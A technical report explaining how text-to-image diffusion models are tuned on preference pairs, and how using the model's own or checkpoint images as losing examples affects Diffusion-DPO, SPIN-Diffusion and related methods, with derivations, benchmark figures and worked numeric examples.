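# Self-generated negative examples in the preference training of image generators

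## How image generators learn from preference pairs

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train the generator on a very large collection of captioned images. They then tune it, because a picture can be technically plausible and still not match what the person asked for or would like to look at. A common method uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two images for the same prompt, and a person has marked the better one as the winner and the other as the loser. Training on these pairs moves the generator towards images like the winner and away from images like the loser.

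Such pairs are expensive to collect and become outdated during training. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that established methods often need millions of ranked pairs, and that people collect these pairs before training starts, while the generator changes throughout. As training continues, the images in the dataset look less like what the model now produces, and more of the training goes into correcting mistakes the model no longer makes.

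Researchers have tried using images from the model in training, images from an earlier copy of it, and automatically altered training data as the losing images. This report counts all three as self-generated negatives. They take few resources to produce, and images from the current model are never out of date. However, nobody has checked that the self-generated image is the worse of the two. How much that matters depends on how Diffusion-DPO, the standard method, uses the losing image.

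### Predicting noise

Most of the evidence concerns diffusion models, and in particular the Stable Diffusion family: the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). A diffusion model trains on a simple exercise. Take an image $x_0$, pick a time step $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The two coefficients set the proportions of image and noise. The picture is slightly grainy at small $t$ and almost entirely noise at large $t$. The network receives the noisy image, the time step and the prompt $c$, and predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted and true noise, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and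 removes some of the predicted noise at each step until a clean picture is left. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which takes much less computation.

The noise error is also a rough measure of how readily the model would produce that kind of image for the prompt. The model separates images it would readily produce from the noise well, so their error is low.

The simplest way to tune a diffusion model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which repeats the model's original training on a smaller set of good images. In *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), following earlier work, describe SFT as stable in training but weaker at generalising than methods based on reinforcement learning. SFT also gives the model no examples of what to avoid; preference pairs provide those examples.

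### From a preference to a loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) began as a way to tune language models. It assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which every image $x$ has a hidden score $r(c, x)$ for the prompt $c$. A person prefers image A to image B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, each image has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's score is 1.5 higher, A's chance is about 82%.

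Tuning should raise the score of the generator's images without letting the generator wander too far from where it started. The starting point is the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) works through the consequence. The best possible model $\pi^*$ under this trade-off has a closed form:

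$$\pi^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\, \exp\big(r(c,x)/\beta\big)$$

In words, the best model makes each image more or less likely than the reference model does, according to its score. $Z(c)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x|c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so subtracting the scores of two images for the same prompt cancels it and leaves a comparison of probabilities. Developers can therefore put the model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the pairs directly, without a separate network to estimate the scores.

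For a diffusion model there is an obstacle. Its probability of producing one particular image is very expensive to compute, because a great many denoising paths could have ended there. Wallace and colleagues found a way round this in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced Diffusion-DPO. They scored whole denoising paths where DPO scores finished outputs. They then used Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of convex functions, to replace the loss over a path with an upper bound that needs only one random time step at a time. Finally, they swapped the model's own paths to an image for the ordinary noising process, which is trivial to sample. Each step of a diffusion model is Gaussian, so the log-probabilities turn into squared noise errors. For one pair at one time step the loss is

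$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\kappa\Big[\big(\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w)\|^2\big) - \big(\|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^l)\|^2\big)\Big]\Big)$$

The superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and the loser. For readability, the formula omits the prompt and the time step as inputs.

- $\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w)\|^2$ is the trained model's noise error on the winner, and $\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w)\|^2$ is the reference model's error on the same noisy image. Their difference is negative when training has made the model better at denoising the winner.
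- The second round bracket holds the same difference for the loser. The loss rewards the model for making this one positive.
- $\kappa$ is the combined scaling coefficient. It multiplies $\beta$, the number of time steps $T$ and a weight that depends on the noise level.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

Training averages this loss over many pairs, time steps and noise samples. The result only approximates the DPO loss because of the bound and the swapped paths.

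### The implicit reward, with an example

The formula contains a score for single images. Write

$$\hat r(x) = \kappa\big(\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2\big)$$

This quantity, the implicit reward, is positive for an image whose noise the trained model predicts better than the reference model does, and negative when it predicts worse. The margin is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, and the loss simplifies to $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$. A single estimate of the implicit reward is noisy because it depends on the randomly drawn time step and noise, so He and colleagues average over ten draws when they use it to rank images.

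In an example with a combined coefficient of 5,000, the trained model and the reference model start out identical, so every difference is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. After some training, the model's error on the winner has fallen by 0.0002 relative to the reference, and its error on the loser has risen by 0.0001. The winner's implicit reward is now $5{,}000 \times 0.0002 = 1.0$ and the loser's is $-0.5$, which gives a margin of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.20. The coefficient has to be large because changes in the noise error are so small. He and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5,000 in their main experiments, although their formula then halves it.

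Further training on this pair has less effect because its gradient is scaled by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has dropped from 0.50 to 0.18. Pairs that the model already separates therefore contribute little to training, and hard pairs contribute more. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* ends its derivation with a simplified loss that drops the logistic function and keeps only the weighted difference of errors. With that loss, the gradient is no longer scaled down as the margin between winner and loser grows.

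The margin also reaches 1.5 if the error on the winner *rises* by 0.0001 and the error on the loser rises by 0.0004. The loss is again 0.20, but the model has become worse at denoising both images. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so the winner need not improve. The loser therefore has considerable influence on the final model. It determines which features the model unlearns, and the model can unlearn useful ones if the loser shares most of its features with the winner or is actually the better image.

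### The Pick-a-Pic data

Human preference pairs usually come from a public dataset. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application where anyone with a Gmail or Discord account could type a prompt and receive two images. The user picked the better one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and this continued until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, the researchers also tried showing four images at once, and two images without the option of a tie. Two images with ties gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged.

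In Pick-a-Pic, an image that wins one round stays on screen and may lose the next. A "loser" is therefore an image judged worse than the image it was paired with, and many losers are good pictures.

Later work mostly uses the second version of the dataset. After removing the 12% of pairs that ended in a tie, He and colleagues count 851,293 pairs for 58,960 distinct prompts, or roughly 14 per prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned descendant of SD1.5) and several variants of SDXL. The developers also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the picture. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns, in part, which generator and settings produced the better picture.

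For the same reason, the staleness problem exists before training begins. When a developer tunes SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, the losing images come from other models, and some of their faults may be ones that SD1.5 never had. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) call this distributional shift in their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*. They treat it as a particular weakness of DPO, whose results depend heavily on how well the training pairs match the model as it changes.

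The labels are also noisy. Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and coworkers to guess which image the original user had preferred. They scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, with half a point given when only the guesser or only the user called a tie. The guessers did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt, so the figure understates how consistent the users were. It still shows that another person often cannot tell which image in a Pick-a-Pic pair is labelled as worse. Self-generated losers should therefore be compared with these imperfect labels rather than with perfect ones.

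### Scorers and benchmarks

Human evaluation is slow, so most comparisons between tuning methods rely on external scorers, separately trained models that estimate how much people would like an image. Two common scorers, PickScore and HPSv2, are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network trained to convert matching texts and images into similar vectors.

Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on 583,747 examples from the first version of Pick-a-Pic to estimate which image a user of that application would choose. On unseen prompts, it predicted the user's choice with 70.5% accuracy, slightly more accurate than people asked to guess that choice. They noticed that PickScore often picks a prettier image than plain CLIP does, though sometimes that image follows the prompt less faithfully.

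*Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced HPSv2 and its training data, 798,090 human choices on 433,760 pairs of images. Fifty-seven employed annotators made the choices, and the images came from nine generators and real photographs. The paper also introduced a benchmark of 3,200 prompts in four styles: animation, concept art, painting and photo.

For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators spent two months judging images generated from 8,878 prompts written by real users. They rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt. These rankings yielded 136,892 compared pairs, which *ImageReward* used to train a scorer of the same name.

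The aesthetic score, by contrast, comes from a small predictor built on CLIP's image features and trained on people's ratings of how good pictures look. It does not use the prompt, so an attractive picture can score very well even if it shows the wrong thing.

Liu and colleagues collected figures on how often each scorer agrees with human choices, in per cent of pairs:

| Scorer | ImageReward's data | HPSv2's data | Pick-a-Pic v1 |
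|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| Aesthetic score | 57.4 | 72.6 | 56.8 |

PickScore and HPSv2 each outperform the other scorers on the kind of data they trained on, but HPSv2 slightly outperforms ImageReward on ImageReward's own pairs. The aesthetic score, which does not use the prompt, is no better than chance on Pick-a-Pic but beats ImageReward on HPSv2's data. This suggests that people made many of the choices in HPSv2's data on looks alone. No scorer in the table is reliable enough by itself to determine which of two similarly performing tuning methods is better.

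Researchers also need prompts to generate images from. PartiPrompts is a list of 1,632 English prompts, each with one label for its subject area and another for what makes it difficult. The list has no scorer of its own, so a result "on PartiPrompts" is always a PickScore, an HPSv2 score or the like for images made from those prompts. He and colleagues describe the full list as their test set, while *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on generators that need only a few denoising steps, uses a balanced subset of 500.

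GenEval and DPG-Bench test only whether the picture contains what the prompt specified. GenEval uses short prompts and an object detector to check that the image has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. DPG-Bench uses long, dense prompts and checks the details one by one with a model that answers questions about images. The checking models were trained to recognise objects or answer questions and were not fitted to preferences, so the two benchmarks give a partly independent view. *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on these and similar tests, even leading models often attach attributes to the wrong object or misplace things in the scene.

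### What Diffusion-DPO achieved

The experiments in *SAIL* include Diffusion-DPO as a baseline, which makes it possible to see what the standard method adds to an untuned model. These are average scores on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts that the developers had held back from training:

| Model | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, untuned | 20.62 | 26.21 | −0.01 | 5.38 |
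| SD1.5 with Diffusion-DPO | 21.07 | 26.57 | 0.21 | 5.48 |
| SDXL, untuned | 22.13 | 26.80 | 0.69 | 6.04 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | 22.59 | 27.27 | 0.93 | 6.02 |

The scales are compressed, so small differences in score can be meaningful. PickScore's training objective uses the logistic function to convert the gap between two scores into a probability. If the published averages are on that same scale, a gap of 0.45 corresponds to a predicted preference of about 61% for the tuned SD1.5 over the untuned one, which is a clear but moderate improvement. For both models, the gain on the HPSv2 prompts was smallest for photographs and largest for animation. SDXL's aesthetic score did not rise.

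The PickScore results in this table deserve some suspicion. PickScore was trained on the first version of Pick-a-Pic and the generator on the second, so both learned the tastes of the same users, along with their preference for certain generators and settings. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that gains are inflated when a scorer evaluates a model tuned on that scorer or a closely related one. The agreement of HPSv2 and ImageReward is better evidence because they had other annotators. Stability AI was convinced enough by the method to apply Diffusion-DPO to the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3.

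*Diffusion-RPO* (2024) compares several tuning methods and reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains only on the winning images, greatly improved SD1.5 but made SDXL worse. On SD1.5, SFT roughly matched the paper's own preference method, which beat Diffusion-DPO on most scorers. The likely explanation is that Pick-a-Pic images are on the whole better than what SD1.5 draws, so imitating the winners helps it, whereas SDXL already draws better than many of them. Diffusion-DPO still improved SDXL, because even a pair of mediocre images shows which of the two is better. A strong generator therefore learns mostly from the comparison between winner and loser, which makes the choice of loser important.

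Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Linear-DPO* (2026), one of many later refinements, reports that SDXL with Diffusion-DPO scores 0.2868 on HPSv2 for Pick-a-Pic prompts. That is 28.68 on the scale of the table above, 1.4 points higher than He and colleagues measured for the same method and base model. This difference is about three times the improvement they credit to Diffusion-DPO. Different sampling settings or a different version of the scorer could explain the gap. A claim that a new kind of loser beats Diffusion-DPO therefore means little unless the same researchers ran both methods under the same conditions.

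## What makes a negative example hard, and when that helps

A losing image is useful for training only while the model does not yet clearly separate it from the winner. Researchers call such an image a hard negative. A generator's own images are natural candidates, because they contain the faults it currently produces. But as the loser becomes more similar to the winner, the label is more likely to be wrong, and the model may unlearn more features that it should keep.

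Papers use "hard" for two different properties. A pair is hard for the model if its margin is near zero or negative, and close if an external scorer gives both images nearly the same score. Hard pairs are often close, but not always. Every margin is exactly zero before training starts, so even a pair with an obvious winner is hard until the model has learned it.

### How the loss weights a pair

For a pair with margin $m$, the gradient of the Diffusion-DPO loss is

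$$\nabla L = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m$$

Here $\nabla m$ is the direction that widens the margin, and $\sigma(-m)$ determines how strongly the pair pushes the model that way. A margin of 4 gives a weight of about 0.02, and a margin of 0 gives 0.5. A margin of −2, which means the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, gives 0.88, nearly 50 times the weight at a margin of 4. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Diffusion-SDPO* that this factor multiplies the winner's and the loser's contributions equally, so it changes the size of the update but not its direction.

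If every rejected image is badly blurred, the model soon learns to separate blurred images from sharp ones, and further passes over the data change it very little.

However, a pair of nearly identical images can have a large weight, such as 0.5, and still provide almost no useful training signal. $\nabla m$ is the difference between two gradients, one from each image. If the training code adds the same noise to both images, the gradients nearly cancel. If it draws separate noise for each image, the difference between the gradients comes mostly from the noise.

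### Wrong labels in close pairs

The weight also takes the label for granted. Suppose that a share $p$ of similar pairs have the wrong label, and let $m$ now be the margin of the truly better image over the worse one. Correct labels push this margin up with weight $\sigma(-m)$, and wrong labels push it down with weight $\sigma(m)$. Since the two weights add up to one, the average push is

$$(1-p)\,\sigma(-m) - p\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - p$$

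At zero margin this equals $0.5(1-2p)$. With 30% wrong labels, 0.2 of the original 0.5 remains, and with 50% nothing does. The same formula gives the push at other margins:

| Margin of the better image | All labels correct | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.28 |

When 30% of the labels are wrong, the push reaches zero at a margin of about 0.85, and training on these pairs beyond that makes the model worse at telling the images apart. Mislabelled pairs gain weight as the model improves, because a model that has learned the right preference ranks their images in the opposite order from the label. A developer who searches for low-margin pairs late in training will therefore collect many of the labelling errors.

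Labeling errors are more common when the two images are close in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the lower-scoring image 12% of the time when the score gap is 2, and 49.5% of the time when it is 0.02. A loser that is at least as good as the winner is a false negative, and this risk is particularly high for a self-generated loser that nobody has compared with the winner.

### When the winner gets worse too

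Even with correct labels, the loss can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both images, as long as its error rises more on the rejected image than on the preferred one. Language-model researchers call this likelihood displacement.

Fu and colleagues tracked the errors on the winner and the loser while tuning SD1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps. The margin widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise, and the quality of generated images could deteriorate as training went on.

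Their remedy starts from what a single small update does to the winner. Let $g^w$ and $g^l$ be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's errors, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight on the loser, which is 1 in Diffusion-DPO. Leaving out the logistic factor, the winner's error changes by approximately

$$-\eta\big(\|g^w\|^2 - \lambda\, g^w \cdot g^l\big)$$

The winner's error rises if the second term exceeds the first. Fu and colleagues therefore limit $\lambda$ to at most $\|g^w\|^2 / (g^w \cdot g^l)$ when the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, raising the loser's error does not raise the winner's. In a two-dimensional example with $g^w = (1, 0)$ and $g^l = (2, 1)$, the denominator is 2 and the limit is 0.5. Diffusion-DPO would raise the winner's error here, and halving the loser's weight would leave it unchanged.

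The formula also shows that, at the standard weight of 1, a similar loser is dangerous only if its gradient is longer than the winner's. Images that share many features tend to give gradients that point the same way, which makes their inner product large. But if the two gradients are equally long, the inner product cannot exceed $\|g^w\|^2$, and the update is safe. At the network's output, the squared length of the gradient is the noise error, so every update that raises the loser's error also increases the loser's influence on the next update. Only the logistic weight, which shrinks as the margin grows, counteracts this.

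Calculating the limit from the gradients of all the network's parameters would take too much compute, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients at the output and reduce $\lambda$ by a fixed safety allowance. Their guarantee that the winner's error will not rise holds, strictly, only when the limit is calculated from all the parameters' gradients and the steps are very small. They report better preference, aesthetic and prompt-alignment scores on SD1.5, SDXL and Ovis-U1, a model that both generates and interprets images.

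*PrefPI* (2026) takes a simpler precaution with a diffusion model that generates trajectories instead of images. In its version of Diffusion-DPO, the current model generates a new batch each round, and a ranking rule selects winners and losers from it. The loss caps the loser's contribution and penalises any rise in the loser's error beyond the cap. Together with other changes, this made training substantially more stable.

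Models that produce text show the same pattern. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers both fell sharply, including on unseen test data, and identified the similarity between the two answers as an important cause. *ACPO* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Under standard DPO, the preferred answer's implicit reward rose at first, then declined markedly after about 1,000 steps. The paper's remedy keeps that reward roughly steady, so that most of the change occurs in the rejected answer's reward.

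*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) does not treat the decline as a defect. It argues that preferred answers are often already among a language model's most probable outputs, so learning a broad preference spreads probability over many more good answers and leaves less for each of the original ones. Similarly, an image generator might learn to make new good pictures while becoming less likely to reproduce a particular winner. A rising noise error is therefore a reason to check the pictures, which did get worse in the SD1.5 experiment.

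### Why a model's own samples reduce bias

The theoretical case for self-generated negatives comes from noise-contrastive estimation, a method for training a model to pick the right label from a very long list. Comparing the right label with every other label is slow, so the method compares it with a short list of sampled negatives. Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, calculated how far the gradient from the short list differs from the gradient of the full comparison. The difference, or bias, is

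$$b(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \big[p_\theta(y|x) - \gamma_\theta(y|x)\big]\,\nabla s_\theta(x,y)$$

For an input $x$, $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the model's score for label $y$, and $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives $y$ among all labels. The probability that $y$ is on the short list and the model then picks it from that list is $\gamma_\theta(y|x)$. If $p_\theta(y|x)$ and $\gamma_\theta(y|x)$ are equal for every label, the bias is zero.

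Suppose there are 10,000 labels and the model gives a probability of 40% to one wrong label. The full comparison would mainly correct that mistake. Nine negatives drawn uniformly at random include that label less than 0.1% of the time, while nine drawn from the model's own probabilities include it about 99% of the time.

Zhang and Stratos proved that the bias is zero if the negatives are independent draws from the model and the model's probabilities already match the data. The full gradient is also zero in that case, so the proof shows only that these negatives do not, on average, push a correct model away from the right answer. For a model that still makes mistakes, they give an approximate argument that the bias shrinks as the model improves. They also measured the bias on entity linking, which matches a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge base, and found it far smaller with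 hard negatives than with random ones.

The proof assumes a finite set of labels and a model that turns its scores into probabilities over the candidates. Diffusion-DPO meets neither assumption, because it compares two images from an unlimited range and does so relative to a reference model. A prompt also has countless good pictures, whereas in entity linking every entry other than the right one is wrong.

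Suppose a developer uses a fixed set of good images as winners and the generator's current images as losers. Once the generator's images are as good as the winners, the loser is actually the better image in about half of the pairs. About half of the labels are then wrong, so the average push at zero margin is zero. The theory therefore gives some support for using self-generated losers to bring a generator up to the level of its winners, but no reason to expect them to improve it beyond that level.

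### Experiments with close pairs

The image experiments also test whether close pairs are worth including at all. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2024) proposed starting with the clearest pairs and adding closer ones later. In two of the three datasets, the untuned model generated 500 images per prompt. A scorer rated the images, and the researchers sorted the pairs into five batches by score gap. Training began with the widest gaps and added the next batch every 400 steps, then used all five batches from step 1,600 to step 10,000. A minimum gap excluded pairs with nearly equal scores.

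The order of the pairs made a modest difference for SD1.5. On prompts about animals, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.2827 with ordinary DPO to 0.2856 with the curriculum, and the aesthetic score rose from 5.71 to 5.82. On DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts, the HPSv2 gain was 0.0009, less than the reported variation between runs. The HPSv2 score of a latent consistency model, a generator that needs only a few denoising steps, rose much more on the animal prompts, from 0.2990 to 0.3237.

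The scorer that ranked the training pairs also graded the results, so these gains may partly reflect the scorer's own quirks. The ratings from nine human evaluators, on a scale from 1 to 5, are more informative:

| SD1.5 | Fit to the prompt | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 2.28 | 3.51 |
| Ordinary DPO | 2.82 | 2.91 |
| Curriculum DPO | 3.18 | 3.66 |

The evaluators found the images from ordinary DPO less attractive than those from the untuned model, although the automatic aesthetic score on the animal prompts had gone up. The curriculum avoided that decline. The main comparison does not show whether the close pairs contributed, because it includes no model trained only on the easy batches.

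In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared training pairs with wide and narrow score gaps. They generated four images per prompt, giving six possible pairs, and scored the images with ImageReward. Training on the pair with the widest gap improved the model fastest and furthest, training on the pair with the narrowest gap improved it only slowly, and training on all six pairs came out in between. Chen and colleagues conclude that pairs with marginal differences can degrade DPO. In this experiment, though, the close pairs still helped a little on their own, and the harm came from mixing them with wider-gap pairs.

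Part of the advantage could come from better winners rather than the wider gap itself. The widest gap is always between the best and worst of the four images, so the winner is always the best one available, while the winner in the narrowest pair may be the second or third best.

Their own method, Group Preference Optimization (GPO), replaces pairs with groups. Each image gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

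where $r_i$ is its score and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Training lowers the noise error on images with positive weights and raises it on images with negative ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of four images with scores of 0.90, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. Pairwise DPO would treat the third image's win over the fourth like any other win. The GPO weights are about 1.73, −0.50, −0.59 and −0.64, so the model learns to favour the first image and treats the rest almost alike.

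GPO's weighting handles near-ties inside a group that has a clear winner, but it inflates the differences when all the images are nearly equal. If four images score 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives them weights of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. GPO skips a group only if all its scores are identical. The default group size of 32 makes a group of nearly equal images less likely but still possible.

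Even so, GPO trained on all the images did better than DPO trained on the widest gaps. When an object detector scored the images, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the right number of objects in 61.1% of cases, up from 41.8%. The method depends on the generator sometimes succeeding by itself. Wan2.1, a small generator that rendered text correctly in only 1.1% of cases before training, reached just 2.3%. Chen and colleagues also warn that training a model on its own images reduces their variety. They limited this loss with a very small learning rate.

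*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) leaves out close pairs by requiring a minimum score gap, and notes that a higher threshold gives clearer pairs but fewer of them. The right threshold depends on how reliable the scorer is. Common scorers agree with human choices 57% to 83% of the time, which suggests caution with small gaps.

### Hard prompts and hard pairs in language models

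A hard prompt, one the model mostly answers poorly, does not necessarily produce hard pairs. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) rated each prompt by the average score of a language model's answers, then paired the best of five answers with the worst for training. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest quarter of prompts won 24.2% of its comparisons on a standard benchmark, after a correction for answer length, against 29.5% with the same number of easier prompts. For a stronger model of the same size, the gap almost disappeared (34.3% against 34.8%). Ordering prompts from easy to hard did not help, so the success of Curriculum DPO, which orders pairs by their score gap, does not extend to ordering prompts.

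Hard prompts can also produce wrong labels. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), human experts rechecked mathematical answers that an automatic checker had accepted. They found that 28% of the accepted answers were wrong when the model had needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, and 49% were wrong when it had needed five to eight. If training uses one of these wrong answers as the winner, the pair may compare two wrong answers.

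The best evidence for hard pairs also comes from mathematics. Rao and colleagues have the model correct its own failed solution, check that the corrected reasoning leads to the known answer, and use the failed solution as the loser. The two texts share much of their reasoning and differ where the mistake occurred. On Llama-3.1-8B, this averaged 22.2 on five benchmarks, compared with 20.7 for a method that searched 16 attempts for a winner, and took about a fifth of the time. But with two attempts, the search method scored 21.7, so most of the gap came from searching less. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) also reports gains from solutions that are almost correct. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) keeps difficult pairs but uses them for supervised fine-tuning, which avoids making a loser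 less likely when it may be nearly as good as the winner.

A mathematical answer can be very similar to the correct one and still be definitely wrong, which can be checked against a known answer. Similar checks exist for narrow requirements in images, such as the number of objects or the spelling of a word. But a scorer or a person usually has to judge which of two pictures looks better, and their judgement is least reliable when the pictures are similar.

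## Using the model's own images as the losing examples

Developers can avoid judging each pair of images by always treating a good image from a dataset as the winner and the generator's own image for the same prompt as the loser. This requires only one good image per prompt, so it suits the many datasets that have a single picture for each caption. Most of the self-generated negatives in this section come from checkpoints, copies of the generator that developers save before or during tuning.

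### How SPIN-Diffusion works

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, began as a method for language models. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, adapted it to image generators and called the result SPIN-Diffusion. Training runs in rounds:

1. The latest checkpoint generates an image for each prompt in the dataset. In the first round, this checkpoint is the untuned model.
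2. A copy of the checkpoint trains on pairs, with the dataset image as the winner and the generated image as the loser.
3. The trained copy becomes the new checkpoint, and the next round starts with fresh losers.

The name comes from a game between two players. The main player learns a scoring function that gives dataset images higher scores than generated ones. The opponent tries to generate images that score highly, and pays a penalty for moving away from the last checkpoint. Training could alternate between the two players, but Yuan and colleagues take over a shortcut from the original SPIN method for language models. It restricts the scoring function to

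$$f(x) = \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(x|c)}{p_{\theta_k}(x|c)}$$

where $p_{\theta_k}$ is the checkpoint at the start of the round, $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. (Yuan and colleagues apply this to whole denoising paths; the formula shows only the finished image.) The opponent's best reply is to make each image $\exp(f(x)/\lambda)$ times as likely as the checkpoint did, up to a constant. With this choice of $f$, the result is exactly $p_\theta$. A model that has learned to tell the two kinds of image apart is therefore already the improved generator, and one training run serves both players.

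With the logistic function, the loss for one pair at one time step is

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(-\kappa\Big[\big(\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_{\theta_k}(x_t^w)\|^2\big) - \big(\|\epsilon^g - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^g)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^g - \epsilon_{\theta_k}(x_t^g)\|^2\big)\Big]\Big)$$

The superscript $g$ marks the generated image. This is the Diffusion-DPO loss with the generated image in place of the one a person rejected, and the latest checkpoint in place of the fixed reference model. Yuan and colleagues also derive an exact version that follows the whole denoising path, but it requires storing every intermediate image. Their experiments use the more efficient approximation, which relies on Jensen's inequality and the ordinary noising process, as Diffusion-DPO does.

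Replacing the reference model matters as much as replacing the losing image. All margins return to zero at the start of a round, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5 again. The penalty for moving away from the reference also resets, so over several rounds the model can move much further from the original generator than it could with a fixed reference.

Yuan and colleagues split the gradient of this loss into three parts. "Reweighting" is a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, as in Diffusion-DPO. "Matching" lowers the noise error on the dataset image, as SFT does. "Pushing" raises the error on the generated image. Without pushing, SPIN-Diffusion would be SFT with reweighted examples, so comparing it with SFT on the same winners shows whether the self-generated losers are useful.

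### Why the winners set a ceiling

Pushing the model away from its own images helps only while those images differ from the winners. Once the checkpoint's images have the same distribution as the winners, the winner and loser labels are arbitrary. Any change to the model then affects the average error on both groups equally, so matching the winners and pushing away from the losers cancel out, and the average margin stays at zero.

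The model cannot lower the loss by raising the margin on some pairs and lowering it by the same amount on others either. If one pair reaches a margin of 1 and another falls to −1, their losses are 0.31 and 1.31, which average 0.81, higher than the starting loss of 0.69. Yuan and colleagues prove that a checkpoint matching the winners minimizes the loss, so it has nothing to learn from further rounds.

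Yuan and colleagues also prove that if SFT on the winners could still improve the checkpoint's denoising, then with suitable weights the next round of SPIN-Diffusion will change the model. They conclude that SFT cannot improve on the method's final result. However, the theorem does not show that each round makes the model better.

How the model approaches the ceiling depends on $\lambda$. For a perfectly flexible model with unlimited training pairs, the logistic loss is lowest when

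$$p_{k+1}(x|c) \propto p_k(x|c)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x|c)}{p_k(x|c)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $p_k$ is the generator's distribution after round $k$ and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the winners. The fraction is large for images that are more common among the winners than among the generator's own images. As an example, suppose that 20% of the winners have badly drawn hands, compared with 60% of the untuned generator's images. The formula gives these shares of images with bad hands:

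| After round | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 38% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 28% | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 24% | 20% | 4% |

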